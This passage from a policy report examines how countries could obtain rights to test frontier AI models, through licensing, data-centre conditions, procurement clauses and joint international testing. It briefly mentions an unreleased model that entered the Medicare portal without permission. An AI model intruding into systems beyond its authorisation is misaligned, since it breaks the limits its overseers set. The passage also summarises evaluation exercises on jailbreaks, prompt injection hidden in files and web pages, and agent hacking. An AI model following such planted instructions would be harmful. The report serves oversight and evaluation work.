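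A conflict with the home government is harder to solve. If an order like the one Anthropic received in June had applied while the EU was demanding access to the weights, the company would have had to disobey one government or the other. If it faced prosecution at home, it would probably have obeyed the American order and paid the European fine.

The host country's law could excuse a developer that shows it is under a binding order from its home government, provided it tells the regulator at once. The regulator could then decide whether the untested model should stay on sale. A request from the home government should not be an excuse, because the company can still refuse it. This distinction would have mattered for the White House's reported request in September. If British law had made AISI's access a condition of sale, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have had a commercial reason to ask the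 White House to reconsider.

Washington might respond to such a law by pressuring the host government. In 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American technology companies. He has also dismissed calls for international guardrails on AI, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. Australia or Britain would find it easier to defend a rule that applied equally to American, Chinese and domestic developers and required no more access than the tests needed.

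A country would still depend on the US government if it chose not to pass a testing law. Britain had no such law when the United States imposed restrictions on advanced models. According to MLex, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that those restrictions showed even allies could cut Britain off from critical technology.

### Whether the tester should also enforce

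Penalties are more likely to make developers less candid if the testers can impose them. An engineer might suggest a better way to provoke a failure in a model, but will probably say less if the person asking can also start proceedings for a fine.

In the EU, the European Commission's AI Office evaluates models and supervises their developers, and the Commission imposes the fines. This makes it easy to turn a test result into an order, and officials who understand the evidence can help decide how to respond. It may also make developers more guarded, although the Commission can appoint outside experts, which might reduce this effect.

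The Australian government and the House of Commons committee both prefer two bodies. Australia already has a similar arrangement in aviation, where the Australian Transport Safety Bureau investigates accidents to prevent more of them and the Civil Aviation Safety Authority enforces the rules. Pilots have more reason to be frank with an investigator who isn't trying to punish anyone. But AI testers also examine products before anything has gone wrong, and they sometimes find a danger that somebody has to stop immediately, so publishing a report isn't always enough.

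Separating the tester from the regulator is also less useful if the tester passes everything to the regulator, because a developer will assume that anything it tells the institute could lead to a penalty. The Australian committee proposes extending "limited-use protections", which would stop regulators from penalising companies on the basis of certain information they have to report about possible unauthorised activity. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose a penalty based on the evidence they found. The government has agreed to explore such protections but did not commit to them in its November plan.

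Such protection should cover what a company reports, but not a refusal to allow the test or a lie to the testers. Otherwise a developer could avoid the consequences of almost anything by confessing early. The law could require the institute to tell the regulator when a developer denies it access, gives it false information or has a model that poses an urgent danger. The institute could keep its other conversations with engineers to itself. The regulator would issue the order for access, so the testers would not have to threaten the people whose help they need.

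A separate regulator adds cost, and a small country can't afford two full teams of frontier-model specialists. But the regulator could manage with lawyers, investigators and a few technical staff who can question the institute's findings. It should not share a minister with the institute if that minister is also trying to attract the developer's next data centre. In Australia, placing the new regulator outside the industry department would give companies and the public more reason to trust its decisions.

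## Conditions attached to training, data centres and public contracts

A host government can also bargain for testing rights. Developers need land, electricity and planning consent, and they want government contracts. A government can grant these on condition that its testers get access to the company's models. This binds only companies that want what the government offers. Australian politicians have proposed such a condition for *onshore training*, which means training a model in data centres in the host country.

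### Early access in return for training

The idea came partly from the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), which would benefit from it. ASD's Abigail Bradshaw suggested to the parliamentary inquiry that Australia could force companies that train models there to let the government test their newest models early. She said ASD was learning about abnormal behaviour by AI models "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations", Information Age reported. An official from the prime minister's department said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that train in Australia.

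The committee adopted the idea in its letter of 12 October. It advised the government to let companies train models in Australia only if they showed new ones to security agencies early, according to Xinhua. UA.News, relaying ABC News, names ASD as the agency. The final report, published in late November, recommends early access for "Australian agencies where frontier training occurs here", in the words of Piper Alderman's summary. If the recommendation is that broad, both ASD and the AI Safety Institute could qualify. The government would still have to define "early" in days and decide whether testers would get a version with reduced safeguards.

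The government had not accepted the condition by early December. Its plan of 10 November came four weeks after the letter, and Piper Alderman's list of the duties in the plan does not include the condition. The plan would instead require every frontier company operating in Australia to allow independent evaluation, wherever it trains its models. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the final report's recommendations are now with the government and none is law.

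The planned legislation could include such a condition. In August, the prime minister and the state and territory leaders discussed laws that would include conditions "associated with delivering AI training", although Clayton Utz's *Nine governments, one rulebook* (2026) found it unclear what these would be. According to Mondaq's *Australia's AI Infrastructure Consultation* (2026), a September consultation gave the example that companies authorised to do large-scale training might have to report certain AI incidents to the authorities. The government also asked what other information developers should provide. Incident reports alone would not let anyone test a model, but early access could be added to these requirements.

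For now, the condition would have little to apply to, because copyright law prevents the major companies from training in Australia on Australian content. An official told the inquiry that this was the companies' "key concern". The committee wants the companies to pay for that content as well as grant access, and both requests make other countries look more attractive.

However, one of the committee's copyright proposals could help testers. The committee suggests that developers training in Australia might "disclose, summarise or keep auditable records" of their training data. An evaluator with access to such records could check whether the data included the test questions.

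### Licences and reserved computing

The committee also recommends a licence for facilities such as large data centres, to enforce national standards on power, water and location. It has not settled who would need the licence, who would issue it or how it would fit with planning approvals.

Australia published its expectations of data-centre developers in March 2026. They are voluntary, so they could not oblige anyone to accept a test. The government plans to replace them with binding standards. Mondaq's *Five Decisions That Will Define Australia’s AI Future* (2026) describes this as streamlined approvals in return for mandatory sustainability conditions, and BowerGroupAsia's *Australian Prime Minister Albanese Seeks To Legislate AI Standards* (2026) reports that the government wants to use the approval process as leverage. The proposed requirements for large data centres cover energy, water,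 local communities and skills, but include no right to test a model. Australia is already using its bargaining power to get electricity and water savings, but not to get access to models for testing.

Reserving computing capacity would also help testers. The committee's October letter recommended reserving some for national security and university research, but the final report recommends only that the government consider requiring major projects to set some aside.

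Even a small share would be useful to an institute. One per cent of a 100-megawatt data centre would run roughly 550 to 770 processors, based on the power consumption cited earlier for a cluster of 100,000, which is enough for eight to twelve copies of Kimi K3, the large Chinese open-weight model. An institute could use the processors to retrain open models or to ask secret questions within Australia. But they would not give it access to a closed model, even one running in the same building.

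The Australian Academy of Science's *Australia must leverage the benefits of the AI boom* argues that reserved capacity would not meet the country's needs, and proposes a 2.5 per cent levy on the revenue of AI companies, large cloud companies and data-centre operators. The levy would fund public computing and expertise shared by scientists. Every A$1bn of revenue would yield A$25m, while the Otago Daily Times' *Australia full speed ahead on AI train* put the cost of Australia's new AI Safety Institute at A$30m. The levy would still raise money if companies refused to cooperate with testers, but the government would have to decide to spend some of it on testing.

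### The landlord, the tenant and the training records

OpenAI and Anthropic are waiting for clearance for large Australian data centres that other companies plan to build. The two developers have agreed to be the main buyers of the computing power, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic tell Australia they would welcome data breach rules*.

If only the landlord needs a licence, the government may ask it for access that it cannot give. The landlord controls the doors, cooling and electricity supply, but may not be able to read anything on its tenant's processors. The September consultation raised the possibility of varying companies' duties according to their influence over a facility's construction and operation. For testing, the simplest solution would be to license the tenant too. Alternatively, the landlord's licence could require every lease to a frontier developer to give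 the institute a direct right to test.

A data centre may be used only for inference, which means running finished models for customers. It then holds a working copy of the model and perhaps some records of its use, but the training records can stay in California. Testers with a right to inspect the site would learn little about why the model behaves as it does.

Training a model in Australia does not guarantee that the records are kept there. A developer could do most of the training in Texas and one late stage in Sydney, or run the processors in Sydney and send the logs overseas each night. A well-drafted condition would therefore apply to any model trained even partly in Australia and require the developer to keep a copy of the records there. It would also have to cover models the developer never intends to release, like the one that entered the Medicare portal.

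The size threshold is another possible gap. The proposed data-centre standards would exempt facilities below 30 megawatts, and 30 megawatts can power roughly 17,000 to 23,000 processors at the same power consumption per processor. A facility that size could not handle the largest training runs, but a developer could use it for a lot of reinforcement learning. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) describes large-scale training as a separate category, so the government could base its threshold on the amount of training rather than the size of the facility.

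Hosting also gives a country only limited independence. Bradshaw argued that models hosted in Australia would make ASD less reliant on its connection to the United States. Chris Crozier, the defence department's chief AI and information officer, said the department could not work with technology based offshore, "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". A local copy would protect against a broken cable, but if an American company still operated the model, an order from Washington like the one in June could make the company shut it down in Sydney.

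### Investment deals elsewhere

Britain, the United Arab Emirates, India, South Korea and Canada have offered AI companies incentives to invest, but none of the published terms described here gives the host country a right to test a model.

The British government offers data-centre projects in its AI Growth Zones faster planning decisions and help with power. It asked applicants about electricity, land and local benefits. India's 2026 budget offered foreign cloud companies a tax holiday until 2047 if they served the world from Indian data centres. India also attached a commercial condition that requires these companies to sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller.

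In the United Arab Emirates, the United States, as the developer's home country, set many of the conditions. OpenAI is a main customer for a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that depends on American chips. Under the 2025 agreement between the two governments, the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres and to prevent the diversion of American technology. A host country that needs another government's permission to import chips is in a weak position to also demand access to the model.

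South Korea has handled investment and testing in separate agreements. Its science ministry signed a memorandum with OpenAI in October 2025 about possible data centres outside the Seoul region, and the agreements on testing followed in June 2026. If OpenAI stopped cooperating on tests, the investment memorandum would give Korea no obvious way to respond.

In December 2024, Canada promised up to C$240m to Cohere, a Canadian developer, for computing in a new data centre in Canada. The government was in an unusually strong position to ask for access to Cohere's models, because it was providing money and the company was subject to Canadian law, but it did not ask for access in its announcement.

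The detailed contracts for such projects are mostly confidential, and some may contain terms that governments have not announced. But a parliament would struggle to enforce a secret testing clause. The most likely reason for the lack of public testing clauses is that the officials who negotiate these deals are responsible for jobs and growth, and testers do not take part in the negotiations.

### The government as a customer

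A purchasing contract is easier to use than a planning decision, because governments already buy AI products and routinely set conditions on what they buy. Developers are also keen to have governments as customers. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to American federal agencies for a dollar.

The European Union's model contractual clauses for buying AI, updated in March 2025, are optional terms that public authorities can copy into their contracts. The version for high-risk systems requires the supplier to test the system before delivery, provide technical documentation, keep logs and cooperate with an audit carried out for the buyer. American guidance from April 2025 advises federal agencies to ask for notice before a supplier adds new AI features to a product they already use.

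Neither document was written mainly to give a national institute early access to frontier models, so a host country would need to add to them. The wording below is illustrative.

| Requirement | Possible wording | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Test results | The supplier provides its own and outside test results for the exact version on offer | The supplier chooses which tests to run |
| Trial before a change | The institute may test each new version for 20 working days before the ministry switches to it | Tests only the product the ministry buys |
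| Incident notice | The developer reports within three days if any of its models, released or not, enters a government system without permission | Depends on the developer noticing |
| Audit | The institute may inspect the records needed to explain a serious failure | A reseller may not have the records |

The incident clause would have helped in the Medicare case, even though the intruding model was not for sale, because a contract for ChatGPT can require OpenAI to report incidents in which its other models affect the customer. If OpenAI had agreed to such a clause, it would have had to notify the Australian government by mid-August.

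The audit clause is harder to use. A ministry often buys a model through a cloud company or a consultancy, which can promise only what the developer has promised it, so the developer has to sign the testing clauses itself. It may prefer to lose the sale. The Pentagon, a far larger customer than any Australian ministry, could not persuade Anthropic to loosen its restrictions on autonomous weapons. A request to test a product is easier for a developer to accept, but one ministry's budget will rarely be enough to get access to training records. Federal and state governments would do better to use the same clauses and negotiate together.

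### Bargaining power before and after the deal

The economist Raymond Vernon described in 1971 how bargaining power shifts to the host country after a foreign company invests, which economists call the obsolescing bargain. A mining company can choose between countries before it digs a mine, but it cannot move the mine afterwards, so the host can then demand better terms than it could have obtained at the start.

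Suppose a developer gains *L* by choosing one country over the next best site, and would lose *S* by leaving after it has committed. It will accept conditions that cost it up to *L* before the deal and up to *L* + *S* afterwards.

In a hypothetical example, cheap power makes an Australian site worth $60m more to a developer than the alternative, and a testing condition costs $20m, so the developer accepts the condition. If another country then offers a $50m tax break, Australia's advantage shrinks to $10m, which is less than the cost of testing, and the developer goes to the other country. But if the developer has already signed a contract for computing in Australia and would lose $400m by breaking it, staying is still the better choice.

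A government that plans to attract the investment first and ask for access later faces two problems. Companies know the risk and will want guarantees against new conditions before they build, and a government that breaks such a guarantee will have trouble attracting the next project.

A data centre also differs from a mine because the developer can stop training there and still use it. The developer can do its next training run in another country and use the Australian processors to answer customers' questions. The landlord has sunk its money into the building, but the developer, as tenant, loses little by moving the training, so *S* may be close to zero for a condition that applies only to training.

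| What the government grants | Its position before the deal | Its position afterwards | Practical response to a refused test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to train | Good if the site has a real advantage | Weak, because later training can move | Refuse permission for the next run |
| Planning consent or a licence | Good, since building cannot start without it | Strong against the landlord, weaker against the tenant | Fine the licence holder or refuse an expansion |
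| Public contract | Best before signing | Weakens as staff come to rely on the product; recovers if there is a rival at renewal | Withhold payment or change supplier |

Once a ministry has trained its staff and connected its records to one company's model under a public contract, it would pay much of the cost of leaving. That would make it harder for the ministry to insist on testing later. It should therefore include testing rights in the first contract, keep that contract short and make sure a second supplier could take over.

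The penalty for breaking a condition has to be one a minister would actually impose. If a developer refuses to let ASD test a model a week before launch, closing the data centre would cut off other customers and penalise the data centre's owner, and the developer could still release the model from servers elsewhere. A government is more likely to carry out a smaller threat, such as collecting a fixed charge for each day of delay or refusing to let the developer begin another training run.

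A host government could also require a developer to lodge a deposit, which the developer would lose if it refused a test. Australian states require similar financial security from mining companies to cover the cleanup of their sites. Companies usually build large data centres in stages, so a government could approve one stage at a time and check whether the developer has kept its promises before approving the next.

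### Competition for the same investment

OpenAI told the inquiry that companies decide where to train "across competing jurisdictions". Australian states also compete with each other. By late 2025, New South Wales had streamlined its approvals, and Victoria was creating incentives to chase data centres "ruthlessly", according to the Otago Daily Times. A state that demanded testing access would have risked losing a project to another state. The planned national standards would remove that risk, but a developer could still choose another country.

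The federal government also wants the investment. Prime Minister Albanese warned that legislating for every possible risk could mean "missing out on investment altogether", and the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), argues that Australia "cannot afford to forgo" data centres. The department's Office of AI must both design the standards and "unlock AI training in Australia" (*Office of AI*, 2026). If a developer threatens to go elsewhere, officials with both tasks will be tempted to drop the testing condition, because the public will notice a lost data centre much sooner than a missing test.

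A testing condition would cost developers far less than the other things Australia is asking for. The proposed standards would require large data centres to bring forward enough new renewable generation to offset all their electricity use, while a test would require giving a few testers a secure connection and several weeks with a model. If a developer accepts the energy rules but refuses the test, cost is probably not its main objection. It may be worried about secrecy, the precedent for other countries, or an intelligence agency using the flaws it finds. The government could ease the last concern by giving access to the AI Safety Institute instead of ASD.

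The government would still be unwise to rely on a condition attached to onshore training for access to models. If nobody trains a frontier model in Australia, the condition will produce no tests, and the models Australians use will mostly come from elsewhere anyway. The general duty in the November plan should therefore provide the basic right to test. The government could then use its power over land, electricity and contracts to bargain for what that duty may not provide, such as earlier access, a local copy of the training records and processors for its own testers.

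## Sharing tests between countries

A host country that cannot negotiate much access of its own can still draw on other countries' testing. It can test jointly with them, agree on which country covers which risk, or accept a result that a foreign institute produced alone.

A small country that takes part in a joint test avoids most of the work of designing the test and building the software, but it still needs people who can adapt the questions to its language and laws and judge the answers. If several countries divide the risks between them, each needs expertise in its own area and at least one generalist who can question the other countries' reports. Accepting a foreign result saves the most work, but the country must still check that the result applies to the version its hospitals use and decide for itself how much risk is acceptable.

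### The international network

Most joint testing so far has taken place within the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany, Brazil, Israel and China have since set up their own institutes, according to an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank, but they are not members.

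The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched the network at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from CSIS, another American think tank, points out that the founding statement set no specific goals or mechanisms. The statement only listed what members' cooperation "may include", such as exchanging or jointly developing evaluations. The network cannot require developers to hand over models or members to share results.

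The network was originally called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After Britain and the United States renamed their own institutes, the members discussed a new name for the network at a meeting in Canada in July 2025, but some opposed it (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). They adopted the present name, which leaves out the word "safety", around the time of a meeting in San Diego that December. Britain also took over as coordinator, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*.

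The United States remains active in the network. Its testing centre, CAISI, hosted the San Diego meeting, and NIST (2026) said CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions.

The members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference. By then they had completed their first guidance on good practice, for evaluators outside government and the AI companies. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says they will next work on further guidance, particularly on AI agents.

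### What the joint exercises found

The network carried out three joint exercises between late 2024 and mid-2025. The third had two parts.

| Exercise | Models | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---:|---|
| November 2024: arithmetic, reading and general knowledge | Llama 3.1 405B | 14, in one of three tests | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| February 2025: harmful requests | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | 10 | Singapore; Australia and Japan also ran one language each |
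| July 2025: fraud and data leaks by agents | One closed and one open model, unnamed | 9 | Singapore; France and South Korea ran variations |
| July 2025: hacking by agents | Two open models, unnamed | – | Britain, Australia, European Union |

In the first exercise, three institutes gave the same model the same primary-school maths problems and got different scores. Singapore's institute got 89.9 per cent and the American one 96.4, although both had shown the model the same eight worked examples. The institutes exchanged code and output logs and found that they had set different limits on answer length and extracted the final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 per cent, according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024).

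On a reading test, the American institute scored the model at 82.7 out of 100, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3. The scores differed because the Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining their instructions. Their score is a better guide to what the model can do, while the British one may be closer to what a casual user would get.

The second exercise tested whether models would help with crimes, breaches of privacy or copyright violations, and whether they would resist jailbreaks. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in languages other than English, and weakest against jailbreaks.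 On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in some other languages.

Another AI model scored the answers, and people then checked its scores. They disagreed with it on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of those in Telugu, an Indian language. The most common disagreement was over answers that gave a warning followed by the harmful information, which the scoring model had scored as acceptable because of the warning. A country that relies on automated scores in its own language therefore needs native speakers to check them.

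Adapting a test for another country also requires people who know that country's laws. One prompt was meant to test how the models handled the copyright in T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, but Canadian reviewers pointed out that the copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

In the third exercise, agents received simulated tools and 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly malicious, some hid a malicious instruction in a file or web page, and others were innocent but easy to mishandle. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the closed model passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the open one about 23 per cent.

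The open model scored eight percentage points higher in Farsi than in English on protecting sensitive information. The Canadian researchers who read the transcripts think it was worse at following malicious instructions in Farsi, and often could not operate the tools. They expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. A government that saw only the scores might have concluded that the model was safer in Farsi.

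A country with little computing power can take part in testing by helping to analyse the results. Kenya, Canada and South Korea did this in the hacking tests, without running the models. The test machines had faults, which the models encountered in 13 to 40 per cent of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate the models' ability.

All the models that the network has named were public before the tests, as were both models in the hacking tests. The closed model in the third exercise has not been named, but nothing in the report suggests that it was unreleased. The institutes have learned a good deal about method from the exercises, but have not shown that the network can obtain an unreleased model or share access to one. The United States is not listed as a participant in the second or third exercise, although the third used hacking tests that CAISI had adapted.

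### Dividing the risks

In the third exercise, Singapore led on fraud and leaks, and Britain led on hacking. If this division became permanent, Singapore might stop testing for hacking altogether and rely on Britain's tests.

Sharing tests could save a lot of staff time. In the earlier example, testing 20 models a year in six risk areas took 720 staff-weeks. If six countries took one area each, every country would need 120 staff-weeks for its own tests. If it also spent half a week on each of the 100 reports it received from the other five, its total would be 170 staff-weeks, or about four people instead of 18.

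The arrangement works only if developers give every participant access. If the country responsible for biology cannot get access to a new model, the other five have no biology result, and they may have let their own biologists go. Tests written for one country are also hard to use in another. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks for the third exercise, some of which mentioned the phone company Safaricom and its payment service, M-Pesa. Singapore had to replace both names with Indian equivalents before the tasks made sense in Hindi.

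Australia and Britain are natural partners for such an arrangement because they already exchange intelligence and speak the same language. They have signed a memorandum of understanding on cooperation between their institutes. According to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, they aim to share information on new capabilities, risks and testing methods, do joint research, and support the international network. The department's summary does not mention sharing unreleased models or raw results, or accepting each other's tests.

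Because the Australian institute is so new, most of the help will probably flow from London to Canberra at first. But Australia has some experience to offer, since researchers from Data61, part of the national science agency, contributed to the multilingual exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

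### Accepting another country's result

According to Piper Alderman's summary, the Australian committee's idea is to let offshore developers meet its requirements through the network. The network would have to do more than it does now. The committee wants evaluators to have employee-like access, but the joint exercises mostly used models that anyone could download. In practice, one of the network's members would have to do the test, and Australia would have to decide whether to recognise the result.

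*Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (Chin, Raho and colleagues, 2026) lists harmonisation, standardisation and mutual reciprocity among the ways to make different countries' laws work together. Recognition is a form of reciprocity in which each country keeps its own rules but accepts the other's evidence. The OECD has had a system like this for chemicals since 1981. Governments accept safety data from each other's laboratories if those laboratories followed agreed methods and good practice, but each government decides for itself whether to allow a chemical. CSIS similarly suggests that countries could measure AI models on the same scale and set different limits.

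Countries would need common methods before they could recognise each other's AI tests. The network's guidance covers the choice of tests, the settings, the scoring and the logs, and would probably have prevented Singapore's low score in maths. But it does not yet fully cover agents, whose behaviour worries governments most. An agreement would also have to specify how much effort testers should put into getting the best performance from a model, since effort alone made a nine-point difference in reading.

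The receiving country would need the raw results too, because published reports contain mistakes. In their main analysis of the hacking tests, Seah and colleagues say that Model E performed worse at a higher temperature (a setting that controls how random a model's choices are) and that Model F was unaffected. Their summary swaps the two models. An institute with the logs could check within minutes which version is right.

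A host country could check the scoring of a shared test without reading every transcript. If it read 60 chosen at random and found no scoring errors, it could be reasonably confident that fewer than about 5 per cent of the scores were wrong. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should be as open as possible but withhold dangerous material, such as biological test questions and details of jailbreaks. Two governments could still exchange that material confidentially between security-cleared staff.

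AISI may also need the developer's permission to share its test logs with Australia, because it tests models with the companies' consent. Australian law could deal with this by recognising a British test only if the developer lets AISI share the evidence. If the developer refused, Australia could require its own test.

Finally, the receiving country should have the right to repeat some of the tests. Repeating all of them would waste the effort that recognition is meant to save, but Australia could rerun one in ten without telling the foreign institute in advance which ones. It would need access to the same version of the model, with the same safeguard settings. Recognition should also lapse when the developer changes the model substantially, since otherwise a ministry could rely on test results from an outdated version.

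### Hiring private evaluators

A country can also draw on private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research. Participants in the AI summits of mid-2026 generally agreed that the world needs independent evaluators beyond the government institutes, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

Governments can hire outside evaluators. In 2023, Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce, which later became AISI, took on Apollo and METR's predecessor as partners. *Global AI safety bodies shifting focus to security risks* (Yoo, 2025) reported that South Korea's institute planned to use a sharply increased budget to deepen its partnerships with groups such as Scale AI in 2026. Scale AI is an American company that supplies AI developers with training data and also evaluates models. Meta bought 49 per cent of it in 2025, so South Korea would have good reason to ask another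 evaluator to test Meta's models.

A government that hires outside testers gets their expertise but not access to closed models. If Australia hired METR, METR could start testing an open-weight model or a public chatbot at once, but it would still need OpenAI's consent to test an unreleased OpenAI model. EU law solves this problem by letting experts appointed by the European Commission use the Commission's own right of access. Australia could put a similar clause in its bill.

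Several small countries could share the cost of one private team and all receive its report. They would have to agree on the questions, and on whom the team should warn first if it found something dangerous. They would be competing for the very few people who can do this work, and METR may not want to risk its access at Anthropic by becoming a foreign government's inspector. Even an evaluator that takes no money from developers might find it awkward to criticise a government's institute if it got most of its income from that government.

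### The objection to ten separate tests

AI companies and their supporters worry that every government will demand its own test. In her article for CEPA, where she holds a Google Public Policy Fellowship, Marta Granados Hernández warns of a patchwork of overlapping evaluations with conflicting standards. CSIS similarly argued in 2024 that proving a product safe by ten different measures in ten jurisdictions would be inefficient and often prohibitively expensive.

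Countries have good reason to share general tests. If ten countries each tested a new model for 20 working days, one after another, the testing would take 200 working days, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by then. If they all tested at once, the developer would have to support ten teams and protect ten sets of accounts from intruders.

Granados Hernández concludes that London is currently the best place for an independent evaluation. She reports that AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses in GPT-5 that could have helped users develop biological weapons, and that all of them were fixed before release. A smaller institute might have found only some of the weaknesses.

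If countries had relied on AISI alone, there would have been no independent foreign test of Mythos 5.1 before its release, because AISI did not get the model. A single institute can also make mistakes that nobody else can notice, as Singapore might have done in the maths test if it had worked alone. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the British institute, is sceptical that any one evaluator could set global standards, according to Granados Hernández.

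A second institute would help if AISI made an error or had a dispute with a developer. It would help much less if the American government restricted a model, since an order like the one in June 2026 would shut out both institutes. Two or three capable institutes for each general test would probably be enough. Other countries could then run only short tests of their own languages and systems.

### Bargaining together

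The EU's 27 member states share one law on general-purpose models, so a developer cannot bargain with Portugal and Denmark separately for better evaluation terms.

No other group of host countries appears to have publicly demanded common testing terms from a developer. The network's members came closest with the request that Yoo reported from Seoul, but that was for notice of American restrictions, not for access to models. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh call on countries to coordinate their evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. This would improve the tests but would not by itself give countries access to models.

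In the earlier invented example, a developer would leave a market worth $18m a year rather than accept a test costing $25m. Ten such markets are worth $180m a year together. The developer would keep $155m by staying if all ten accepted the same $25m test, but would lose $70m a year if each required its own, because the tests would then cost $250m. The ten countries therefore gain bargaining power only if they recognise each other's results.

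The network is a poor place to organise this, since the United States is a member and represents its own interests there. A smaller group, such as Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea, could write the same testing clause into their laws or public contracts and each accept the results of a single test. A developer could try to break up the group by offering one member a data centre or earlier access. Britain would be the most valuable partner because of AISI, but it also has the most to lose, since it would risk its existing access to win the same for others.
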